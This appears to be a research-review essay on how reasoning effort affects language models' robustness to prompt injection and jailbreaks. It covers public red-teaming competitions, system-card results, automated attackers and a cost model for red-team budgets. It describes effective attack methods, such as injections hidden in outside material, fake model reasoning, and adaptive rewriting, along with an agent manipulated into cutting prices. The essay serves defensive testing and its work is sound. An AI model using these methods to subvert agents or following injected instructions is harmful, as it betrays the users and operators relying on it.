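Thousands of people have attacked AI agents in public competitions, and some developers publish attack results for the models they release. These tests often use stronger attackers and newer models than laboratory experiments do. But they rarely vary inference compute alone, so differences in models, attackers and added filters can hide its effect.

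### Two public competitions

The AI security company Gray Swan hosted the first large competition on its platform from March 8 to April 6, 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated jobs, such as managing a calendar or looking up medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

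The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. With one attack per job, the models broke 20% to 60% of the rules tested, and with ten, most models broke nearly all of them. Attacks transferred especially well between related models, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A single template, changed only to name the task, made three Gemini models break 45% to 58% of the rules.

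The paper offers little evidence on inference compute. Its abstract reports a limited correlation between compute and robustness, but its discussion calls the evidence "inconclusive". Two comparisons keep the model the same. Turning on reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet marginally more robust, and longer reasoning made a negligible difference to o3-mini. A third compares Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons, with Gemini models that do not, but these also differ in training. In the paper's other tests, reasoning models generally ran at their default effort, which was medium for OpenAI's models. A modest benefit from reasoning would also be hard to detect after ten attacks, because most models had failed in almost every case by then.

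Dziemian and colleagues describe a later competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of the attempts succeeded. To succeed, an injection usually had to make an agent take a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from revealing it.

The organisers switched thinking off for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Attacks on those three succeeded 8.5%, 4.8% and 1.3% of the time. Gemini's rate was the highest in the competition, and the lowest was 0.5%, for Claude Opus 4.5 with thinking off. These rates are weak evidence about the effect of thinking, because the models came from different developers and the three thinking models alone covered most of the range. Only the replay on the two versions of Kimi K2 compared reasoning settings, and the thinking version, which did slightly better, had also been trained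 differently. Dziemian and colleagues plan to test models with thinking both on and off in their next competition.

Entrants could also switch freely between models, whose names the organisers hid, and reuse an attack that had worked on one model against another. This freedom affects the rankings. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most vulnerable model in the competition by a wide margin, but when the organisers ran the same set of attacks on every model, the attacks succeeded against it 45% of the time, less often than against Qwen3 VL 235B (53%) or Amazon's Nova 1 Premier (51%). OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, when entrants already had attacks that worked on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against it.

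A competition that offered one model at two effort levels would have the same problem if entrants could tell which level was easier to beat. Zaremba and colleagues avoided this in their human test by randomising the levels and hiding them from participants.

In the later competition, the most successful type of attack used text that imitates a model's own reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues could not tell whether it would work as well with thinking on. It can work at least sometimes, since *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model treated planted reasoning as its own and leaked simulated user data. The automated attacker in *GPT-Red* also broke more of the competition's scenarios than human red-teamers did, so even a large competition can miss attacks.

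### Thinking on and off in system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's cards are the most useful here because they give results for the same model with thinking on and off. The table covers the cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and Opus 4.8 (May 2026). Each cell shows the share of goals or scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, first with thinking off and then with it on. The coding, computer-use and browsing results are for models without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

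| Model | Card | Tool use, 100 attempts | Coding, 200 attempts | Computer use, 200 attempts | Web browsing, 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Nov 2025 | – | 87.5% → 70.0% | 85.7% → 85.7% | – |
| Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | – | 17.5% → 10.0% | 28.6% → 0.0% | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Feb 2026 | – | 87.5% → 70.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% | 49.4% → 54.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | Feb 2026 | – | 17.5% → 10.0% | 85.7% → 78.6% | 16.2% → 18.8% |
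| Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 14.8% → 21.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 85.7% → 78.6% | 2.8% → 2.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | May 2026 | 20.7% → 15.9% | 100% → 90.0% | 64.3% → 42.9% | 76.7% → 76.0% |
| Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 4.8% → 6.0% | 92.5% → 60.0% | 21.4% → 7.1% | 74.2% → 78.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 14.4% → 9.6% | 95.0% → 57.5% | 64.3% → 50.0% | 46.5% → 62.8% |
| Mythos Preview | May 2026 | – | 2.5% → 0.0% | 14.3% → 21.4% | 10.8% → 14.0% |

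The clearest pattern is in coding, where thinking never helped the attacker. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 38 of 40 scenarios without thinking and in 23 with it.

In web browsing, attacks succeeded more often with thinking on in five of the seven comparisons. Most of the differences are small, but for Opus 4.8 the number of vulnerable scenarios rose from 60 to 81 of 129, which is unlikely to be chance. The share of individual attempts that succeeded rose from 17.8% to 31.5%. Professional red-teamers had developed these attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic then ran them on the other models. The Opus 4.8 result is therefore close to a test of fixed attacks at two levels of compute, and testing only with thinking off would have made the model look much safer than it was with thinking on. However, Anthropic counted only the injections the model saw, and thinking may change which parts of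 a site an agent visits.

The effect of thinking can also reverse when the attacks change. In the November 2025 card, thinking halved the success rate of computer-use attacks on Sonnet 4.5, from 28.4% to 14.2% per attempt. By February 2026, Anthropic had switched to a new attacker, which it requested from Gray Swan because the old one never beat Opus 4.5 with thinking on. Thinking more than doubled the new attacker's success rate against Sonnet 4.5. This reversal could be explained if Gray Swan developed the new attacks against models that were thinking, but the card doesn't describe how Gray Swan made them.

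Whether thinking appears to protect a model can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In computer use, thinking slightly raised the success rate per attempt against Opus 4.7, from 0.39% to 0.46%, but lowered the share of goals that the attacker reached within 200 attempts from 21.4% to 7.1%. There were only 14 goals, so the attacker had about 11 successes across three goals without thinking and 13 on a single goal with it. With thinking, Opus 4.8 also had a slightly higher success rate per attempt, but the attacker reached two fewer goals. Thinking may have protected the model on some goals and left it more exposed on others, although one or two goals are too few to be sure.

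The tool-use test also replays fixed attacks, which Gray Swan chose from the 2025 competition's platform because they worked on many models. Thinking made these attacks more successful against two models and less successful against two others. Anthropic could not explain the increase for Opus 4.6, because Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private. By May 2026, Anthropic thought the benchmark was too easy for its latest models and the results were noisy.

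All these comparisons only test models with thinking on or off, so they can't show whether going from medium to high effort would help. The cards also don't report how many tokens the models spent thinking. For the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic and Gray Swan also ran a week-long contest in which experts attacked several models in 12 scenarios, but the Claude models ran only at high effort.

Other developers publish less. VentureBeat compared several companies' safety documents in 2026. It found that OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 gave only one prompt-injection score, which covered known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services). One score isn't enough to tell whether reasoning made a difference. VentureBeat found no published injection results for Google's Gemini 3 models.

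### When filters do most of the work

Deployed products often add filters that look for attacks separately from the model. Anthropic uses probes, which are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. In the browser test, the safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% of attempts to 0.5% with thinking on, and from 17.8% to zero with thinking off. Someone who tested only the finished product would have concluded that thinking hardly mattered, although without the safeguards it raised the success rate by almost 14 percentage points.

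The safeguards had a much smaller effect in computer use, where they lowered the attack success rate per attempt against Opus 4.8 with thinking on from 7.1% to 5.1%. The effect of safeguards, like that of thinking, therefore has to be measured separately for each type of task.

Filters also make comparisons between companies unreliable. In the week-long contest, the Claude models ran without their extra safeguards, while other companies' models ran as normally offered, possibly with filters. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the organisers asked developers to turn filters off, which makes the models easier to compare but the results less representative of the products people use.

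Later results are harder to attribute to longer reasoning. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. It describes this as near-immunity in Anthropic's own software, so safeguards may explain part of the result. In a more general Gray Swan test, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5 and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. That improvement came with a new model, so it can't be attributed to longer reasoning.

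The software developer Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Opus 4.6. Written rules prohibited the assistant from revealing credentials or running code in response to an email. The attempts could have failed because of the model's training, its reasoning, those rules or weaknesses in the attempts themselves. Willison still advises against deploying an agent where a successful prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

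### How quickly attacks succeeded on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested automated jailbreaks on three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five AI judges rated the answer harmful. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded. A dash marks a test that Franco did not run.

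| Type of attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branching search guided by the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeated rewriting after refusals | 7.7% | 4.7% | – |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes | 0.2% | 0.04% | – |

The repeated-rewriting test covered only some of the requests. Fixed disguises almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Attacks that adapted to the model's replies worked far more often. A tester who tried only old, widely known disguises would have found both models nearly immune.

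When the branching search succeeded, it usually did so early. It could take up to three steps and try several prompts in each. The first step produced 247 of the 477 successes that Franco timed against Fable 5, and 364 of the 670 against Fable 5.1. The totals of 477 and 670 don't match the 393 and 685 jailbreaks the judges confirmed, so the timing data seem to count successes somewhat differently.

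Franco concludes that further steps bring diminishing returns. Against Fable 5.1, the first step succeeded on about 4.7% of requests, and the second and third each succeeded on about 2% of the remaining requests. Some decline is expected even if the attacker never runs out of ideas, because the attack succeeds on the easiest requests first. A search limited to three steps also can't show what 30 would find. In Go, for example, the cyclic adversary's win rate against a searching KataGo rose sharply only late in a long training run.

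The study does not report the reasoning setting for any of the three models. Most Anthropic models default to high effort, but Franco accessed these through a hosted gateway, which may have used other settings. The results therefore can't show whether a jailbreak found at low effort would still work at high effort, or whether early successes would be rarer if the models reasoned for longer.

The differences between the models aren't evidence about compute either. On the two attacks tried on all three, the combined success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5, 5.8% for Opus 4.8 and 8.2% for the newest, Fable 5.1. Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by the time of the Fable 5.1 tests, which may have raised the 8.2% figure. The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree to confirm a jailbreak. If two had been enough, attacks would have succeeded slightly more often on Opus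 4.8 than on Fable 5.1.

Much of Fable 5's advantage came from not answering. It returned text in 56% of attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8 and 76% for Fable 5.1. When the model did return text, the branching search succeeded 9.7% of the time against Fable 5, 10.1% against Opus 4.8 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Franco treats the empty replies as refusals, but a reply can also be empty because a filter blocked the answer or because a reasoning model reached its output limit before writing one. Some of the attempts that reached the limit might have produced a harmful answer if the limit had been higher.

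## What the evidence means for red-teaming budgets

A red team with a fixed budget can search for attacks at the deployed compute setting, or search at a cheaper setting and replay each success at the deployed one. Which approach finds more working attacks depends on what an attempt costs at each setting, how many attempts a success takes, and how often attacks transfer.

### The cost of a confirmed success

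Let c_L and c_H be the cost of one attempt at low and high compute, and let N_L and N_H be the average number of attempts per success at each level. Let t be the share of low-compute successes that work again when the tester replays them once at high compute. Direct search then costs

N_H · c_H

per success. With screening, each candidate costs N_L · c_L to find and c_H to replay. Only a share t of the candidates survive, so the tester needs 1/t of them on average for each confirmed success. The cost is

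(N_L · c_L + c_H) / t

Screening is therefore cheaper when

c_H / c_L > N_L / (t · N_H − 1)

as long as t · N_H is greater than 1. Otherwise a saved attack is no more likely to work at high compute than a fresh attempt, and screening never pays.

The human test that Zaremba and colleagues ran on o1-preview gives N_L = 11.0, N_H = 22.6 and t = 0.19. With these figures, screening is cheaper only if a high-compute attempt costs more than about 3.3 times as much as a low-compute one.

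Automated searches can easily pass that threshold. At GPT-6 Astra's price, reasoning costs 1.5 cents for an attempt with 300 tokens and $1.50 for one with 30,000. Counting only those costs, a confirmed success would cost $33.90 by direct search and $8.76 by screening. Even if low-compute attempts were free, screening would cut the cost by at most a factor of 4.3, because each confirmed success would still take about five high-compute replays.

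Counting human time reverses the result and makes screening more expensive than direct search. If an attempt costs the same at both compute levels, screening needs about 63 attempts per confirmed success, compared with 22.6 for direct search. If each attempt takes $5 of a red-teamer's time on top of the reasoning costs, direct search costs about $147 per success and screening about $298, even if the replays take no human time. An expensive attacking model has a similar effect, because its own reasoning adds the same amount to the cost of an attempt at either level.

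### How much depends on the transfer rate

The 19% transfer rate comes from one 2024 model and pools prompts from four source levels. The formula requires the rate for prompts found at the lowest level only, which could be anywhere from 0% to 75%. The table therefore varies the transfer rate, t, while keeping N_L and N_H fixed. The 12% and 29% rows use the ends of the 95% interval for the pooled rate.

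| Transfer rate t | Screening attempts per confirmed success, if all attempts cost the same | Cost ratio above which screening wins |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 240 | 85 |
| 12% | 100 | 6.4 |
| 19% | 63 | 3.3 |
| 29% | 41 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 24 | 1.1 |
| 75% | 16 | 0.7 |

Screening cannot save money if the transfer rate is below about 4.4%, but above about 53% it saves money even when low-compute and high-compute attempts cost the same. The attempt counts are also uncertain. The break-even cost ratio would be 8.5 if N_H were 1.1 times N_L instead of about twice as large, and 1.6 if it were 3.7 times as large.

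The comparison also applies a stricter standard to screening. An attack that passes screening has worked twice, while one from direct search has worked only once, perhaps by luck. If the tester replays the successes from direct search and a share u of them work again, direct search costs (N_H + 1) · c_H / u per confirmed success.

Nobody measured u in the OpenAI test, but if we use the rough ceiling of 36% for same-level replays, direct search needs about 66 high-compute attempts per confirmed success, and the break-even ratio falls from 3.3 to about 1. The case for screening may therefore be much stronger than the original comparison suggests when a tester needs attacks that work repeatedly.

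Testers can replace these figures with their own by running a small pilot. Finding and replaying 80 candidates would cost about $133 at the prices above. A much smaller pilot would leave the transfer rate very uncertain, since four successes in 20 replays are compatible with any rate from 6% to 44%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only attacks that succeed at low compute, so it leaves out weaknesses that appear only at high compute. One many-shot attack on o1-mini failed at very low compute but worked when the model reasoned for longer, so screening at the lowest level would have found no successful attack to replay at higher levels.

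Relying on a low-compute search also assumes that it keeps producing equally useful candidates. When Ehghaghi and colleagues replayed attacks from a stand-in model on their main target, the success rate rose quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off at 15%. They attribute this ceiling to the quality of the attacks and the target's robustness, so a larger search on the stand-in would not have helped. Their experiment changed the model as well as the compute, but searches at a low reasoning setting could reach a similar limit.

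The surviving attacks may also be very similar. Suppose a tester finds 100 attacks that work at low compute, ten from each of ten types. If 19 still work at high compute but all come from two types, the tester has confirmed 19 attacks but only two weaknesses. A direct search that found eight successful attacks of five types would tell the developer more about what to fix.

When Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker, against a single model, it often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Training against several models encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that beat one model did not always work on the others. Searching for attacks at only one low-compute setting could narrow the results in the same way.

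Real attackers can adapt to the deployed system. Wallace and colleagues replayed human-written injections from a public competition on GPT-5.6. After correcting a grading error, they found that none had worked. GPT-Red, which could test and revise its attacks against the model, still succeeded, though less than 4% of the time. A tester who only replayed the old attacks would have found no weakness.

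Candidate attacks that fail at high compute can still be useful starting points for revised attacks. In Go, an attacker avoided much of the compute needed to train against deep search by building on an earlier attack. A tester who discards every attack that fails on replay loses this saving, which the formula does not include.

### Measuring robustness by the attacker's compute

If effort is measured in attempts, a quick rewording counts the same as a long optimisation. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead count floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2 · N · L operations. Gradient-based attacks, which use the model's weights to improve a prompt, also need a backward pass, which takes about 4 · N · L more.

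A risk-compute curve plots the share of harmful requests on which an attack has succeeded against the average compute used so far. One summary of the curve is the compute at which the attack first succeeds on half the requests. Another is the attack's average efficiency, which is the success gained per unit of compute.

The table shows results for the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models. Compute is in trillions of operations, and the success rates are for a limit of ten steps.

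| Attack | Compute to reach 50%, 0.5B model | Compute to reach 50%, 7B model | Success, 0.5B model | Success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based search | 20.0 | 399.7 | 99% | 73% |
| Rewriting by another model | 15.5 | 38.9 | 99% | 97% |
| Fixed templates | 8.2 | 22.8 | 99% | 94% |

Templates succeed only slightly less often against the larger model, but attacking it takes almost three times as much compute.

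Much of that extra compute may come from running a larger model, however. The 7B model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each token takes about 15 times as much compute. Similarly, if a model reasons for ten times as many tokens, each attempt takes much more compute, and the model looks more robust on this measure even if every attack works as often as before. An attacker using a free or flat-rate service may not pay for the extra reasoning. Testers should therefore report attempts as well as compute.

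The totals in the table are also doubtful as estimates of the full compute an attack uses. By the paper's formula, one call to its 8-billion-parameter judge would take roughly 32 trillion operations, which is more than several of those totals. The comparisons between attacks may still be informative.

The curves can show differences that a test at one budget would miss. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training. Against attacks rewritten by another model, the original was more robust at low attacker compute, but the safety-trained version was more robust at high compute.

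The compute needed for an attack also varied with the type of harm. Against the safety-trained model, fixed templates needed about five times as much compute to succeed on half the harassment requests, the most resistant category, as on half the cybercrime requests, the least resistant. A tester who spreads attempts evenly across categories and reports only the average could miss how vulnerable one category is.

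These tests used open models of at most 8 billion parameters, and none of the attacks were adapted to a specific defence. The tests show how to account for attacker compute, but not how much compute it takes to break a frontier model running at high effort.

### How attempt limits change the result

Attack success also depends on when the tester stops. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five jailbreaks that work through a conversation instead of a single prompt. One test followed each method's original settings and allowed up to 50 interactions. The other allowed ten, with at most three retries per turn and no restarts.

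On GPT-5, the success rate of a method that repeatedly backtracks when a conversation stalls fell from 81.1% to 45.9% under the tighter limit, while that of a method that escalates gradually stayed at about 24% to 25%. The largest drop, about 36 percentage points, was on Llama-3-70B, for a method that can switch between several lines of conversation.

Zhang and colleagues then required three AI judges to agree on each success in the restricted test. The backtracking method's success rate on GPT-5 fell to 11.3%, below the gradual method's 18.3%, although backtracking had looked more than three times as effective under its own settings. A tester who chose methods by their published success rates might have spent most of the budget on the weaker one.

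Testing hundreds of attempts on every request at high compute is expensive, but a statistical model can reduce the number needed. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) assume that each harmful request has its own fixed chance of success per attempt. They use a beta distribution, a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1, to describe how those chances vary between requests.

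Let F(N) be the share of requests on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Given a measurement after n attempts, their model predicts

F(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − F(n)) · (n / N)^α

The exponent α describes how quickly attacks succeed on the remaining requests as attempts increase. It is small when attacks on many requests almost never succeed. With 100 attempts per request, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate.

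According to The Decoder, strong prompt injections against Claude Opus 4.5 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, at least one of 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Some targets must therefore have been much harder than others, or the attempts were not independent. The rise from ten to 100 attempts corresponds to an α of about 0.25, which implies a success rate of about 79% after 1,000 attempts. This projection is rough because it rests on only two data points.

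Testers can use the model to save money at the deployed setting, where 100 attempts per request cost a tenth as much as 1,000. They cannot use it to justify measuring α at low compute and applying that value at high compute. Feng and colleagues treat the fitted values as specific to the attacker, target, judge and set of requests, and longer reasoning may change how the target responds to each request.

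The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as attempts increase. On GPT-4.1-mini, random alterations of a request succeeded less often on the first attempt than a trained attacker's prompts, but overtook them by the fifteenth. A screening test with one attempt per request could therefore discard a method that would do better in a longer search.

### What happens as automated attackers improve

Attackers can use more compute to make better attempts as well as more of them. Wallace and colleagues compared an attacker that made independent attempts with one that used the target's responses to revise its attack. Both succeeded more often with more queries, but revising worked better for the same number of queries, especially when that number was large.

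GPT-Red learned to use this kind of feedback. OpenAI trained it against models that were learning to resist it. This training used about as much compute as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs after initial training. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-Red found successful injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios in a replica of a public competition, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

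Access to the target explains part of that gap. GPT-5.5, which wasn't specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could query the target and revise. GPT-Red's training added to that advantage. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy ones but stopped improving on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept improving.

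Better attackers can weaken the case for screening, because they need fewer attempts at high compute. The trained attacker that Yin and colleagues ran against GPT-5.6-Terra needed about 5.2 attempts per success at low effort and 5.7 at high effort. With a transfer rate of 19%, screening would cut the cost by less than 8% even if low-effort attempts were free, so it would save money only if high-effort attempts cost far more than low-effort ones. With a transfer rate of 50%, it would save money once a high-effort attempt cost about 2.8 times as much as a low-effort one. Nobody has reported this attacker's transfer rate, so deciding whether to screen would require a pilot.

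OpenAI also tried something close to screening on a real system, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red developed attacks in a simulation, then used them on the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. The simulation closely matched the live agent, and OpenAI did not report any difference in reasoning between the two. The result therefore supports developing attacks on a faithful copy, but it doesn't show how often attacks found at low compute still work at high compute.

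Training on GPT-Red's attacks made GPT-5.6 much more robust, but its results varied by test. It resisted 99.95% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which come from the user instead of outside material. On sets of especially strong attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI had kept out of training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. OpenAI ran these evaluations at roughly high reasoning effort, so they don't show whether the model would be weaker at low effort or stronger at the maximum.

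### How to divide the budget

The main argument for searching broadly at low inference compute is that testers can make more attempts. One 30,000-token attempt uses as many tokens as 100 attempts of 300 tokens each, which could cover many more types of attack. Automated attackers also learn more easily against the weaker, low-compute setting. Weaknesses found there matter even if they don't carry over to higher compute, provided that users can choose low effort or an attacker can make the model cut its reasoning short.

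Testing only the system as deployed has the advantage of measuring what people will use. Testers don't have to estimate how well attacks transfer from another configuration, and they can find weaknesses that depend on long reasoning, particular tools or the interaction between the model and its filters. Safeguards can greatly reduce the success of attacks but still leave many working. VentureBeat reports that for Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, safeguards reduced the success rate of computer-use attacks within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

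However, testing only the complete product can miss a weakness in the model that a filter hides, and an attacker may later get past that filter. If the developer can switch the safeguards off, it makes sense to run the same attacks with and without them.

For most automated tests, the evidence supports screening broadly and reserving a fixed amount of the budget for direct search at the deployed setting. Human experts should generally work at the deployed setting, because their time costs the same however long the model computes. They can also try to adapt candidate attacks that narrowly failed there.

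Testers can base the size of the reserve on the weakest attack they want to detect. If a type of attack works on a share p of independent attempts, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success. For a 1% success rate, that means about 300 attempts, which would cost $450 at $1.50 each.

On a $2,000 budget, that would leave $1,550 for screening. With the OpenAI attempt counts and transfer rate and the automated costs above, screening would produce about 177 confirmed successes, and the reserve would add about 13 unreplayed ones. Spending the whole budget on screening would produce about 228. Keeping the reserve thus means about 38 fewer expected successes in exchange for a reasonable chance of finding a weakness that screening cannot detect. The reserve covers only the types of attack the tester tries, so detecting several unrelated weaknesses at the same rate would require more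 attempts.

### What a test report should state

A report should include the model version, the active safeguards, and the compute setting for the search and each replay, including the effort level and the reasoning tokens the model actually used. Results for different ways of using the model belong in separate rows. Anthropic, for example, separates external red-teaming from tests with adaptive attackers, and divides those tests by the environment the model works in.

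The report should describe attempts in the same detail, including how many the tester made per goal, whether the attacker could revise or restart, and how success grew with further attempts. The attacker's effort is also useful to report. *TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) considers both effort per successful jailbreak and success rates when evaluating a defence against attacks spread over a conversation. If no attempt succeeds, the report should still give the number made, because zero successes in 200 independent attempts, for instance, only rule out success rates above about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

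Replays at the original compute level show how much of an apparent drop is due to luck. The tester also has to check the judge. In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) tested four automated jailbreak methods on five open models. When they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, measured success fell by 12 to 24 percentage points. The drop disappeared when they made the judge's verdicts deterministic, so the judge caused it, not the attacked models.

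Monteuuis and colleagues recommend requiring more than five consistent verdicts. A fixed judge could meet that requirement while making the same mistake every time, so people should check a sample of its verdicts. Reports should state how many replays succeeded out of how many were run, rather than require every replay to succeed. An attack that works 80% of the time is clearly dangerous, but it has only an 11% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

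Here is how the main results might look for an invented test:

| Stage | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Low effort, median 300 reasoning tokens | 100 successes in 1,100 attempts |
| Same-level replay | Low effort, one fresh attempt each | 40 of 100 worked |
| Confirmation | Maximum effort, median 30,000 reasoning tokens | 19 of 100 worked |
| Direct search | Maximum effort, median 30,000 reasoning tokens | 13 successes in 300 attempts |
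| Replay of direct successes | Maximum effort, one fresh attempt each | 5 of 13 worked |

Extra reasoning reduced the attacks' success by about half compared with the same-level replay. Without the second row, it would seem to have stopped 81% of them. The direct search shows that new attacks are also possible at maximum effort, and the tester can check whether they exploit the same weaknesses.

Retesting an attack at the maximum effort level is worthwhile even when the product normally runs at a lower one. If the attack still works, the operator can't rely on raising the effort level to stop it. If it fails, the tester should also try it at the default and intermediate levels, because some attacks work best between the minimum and maximum.
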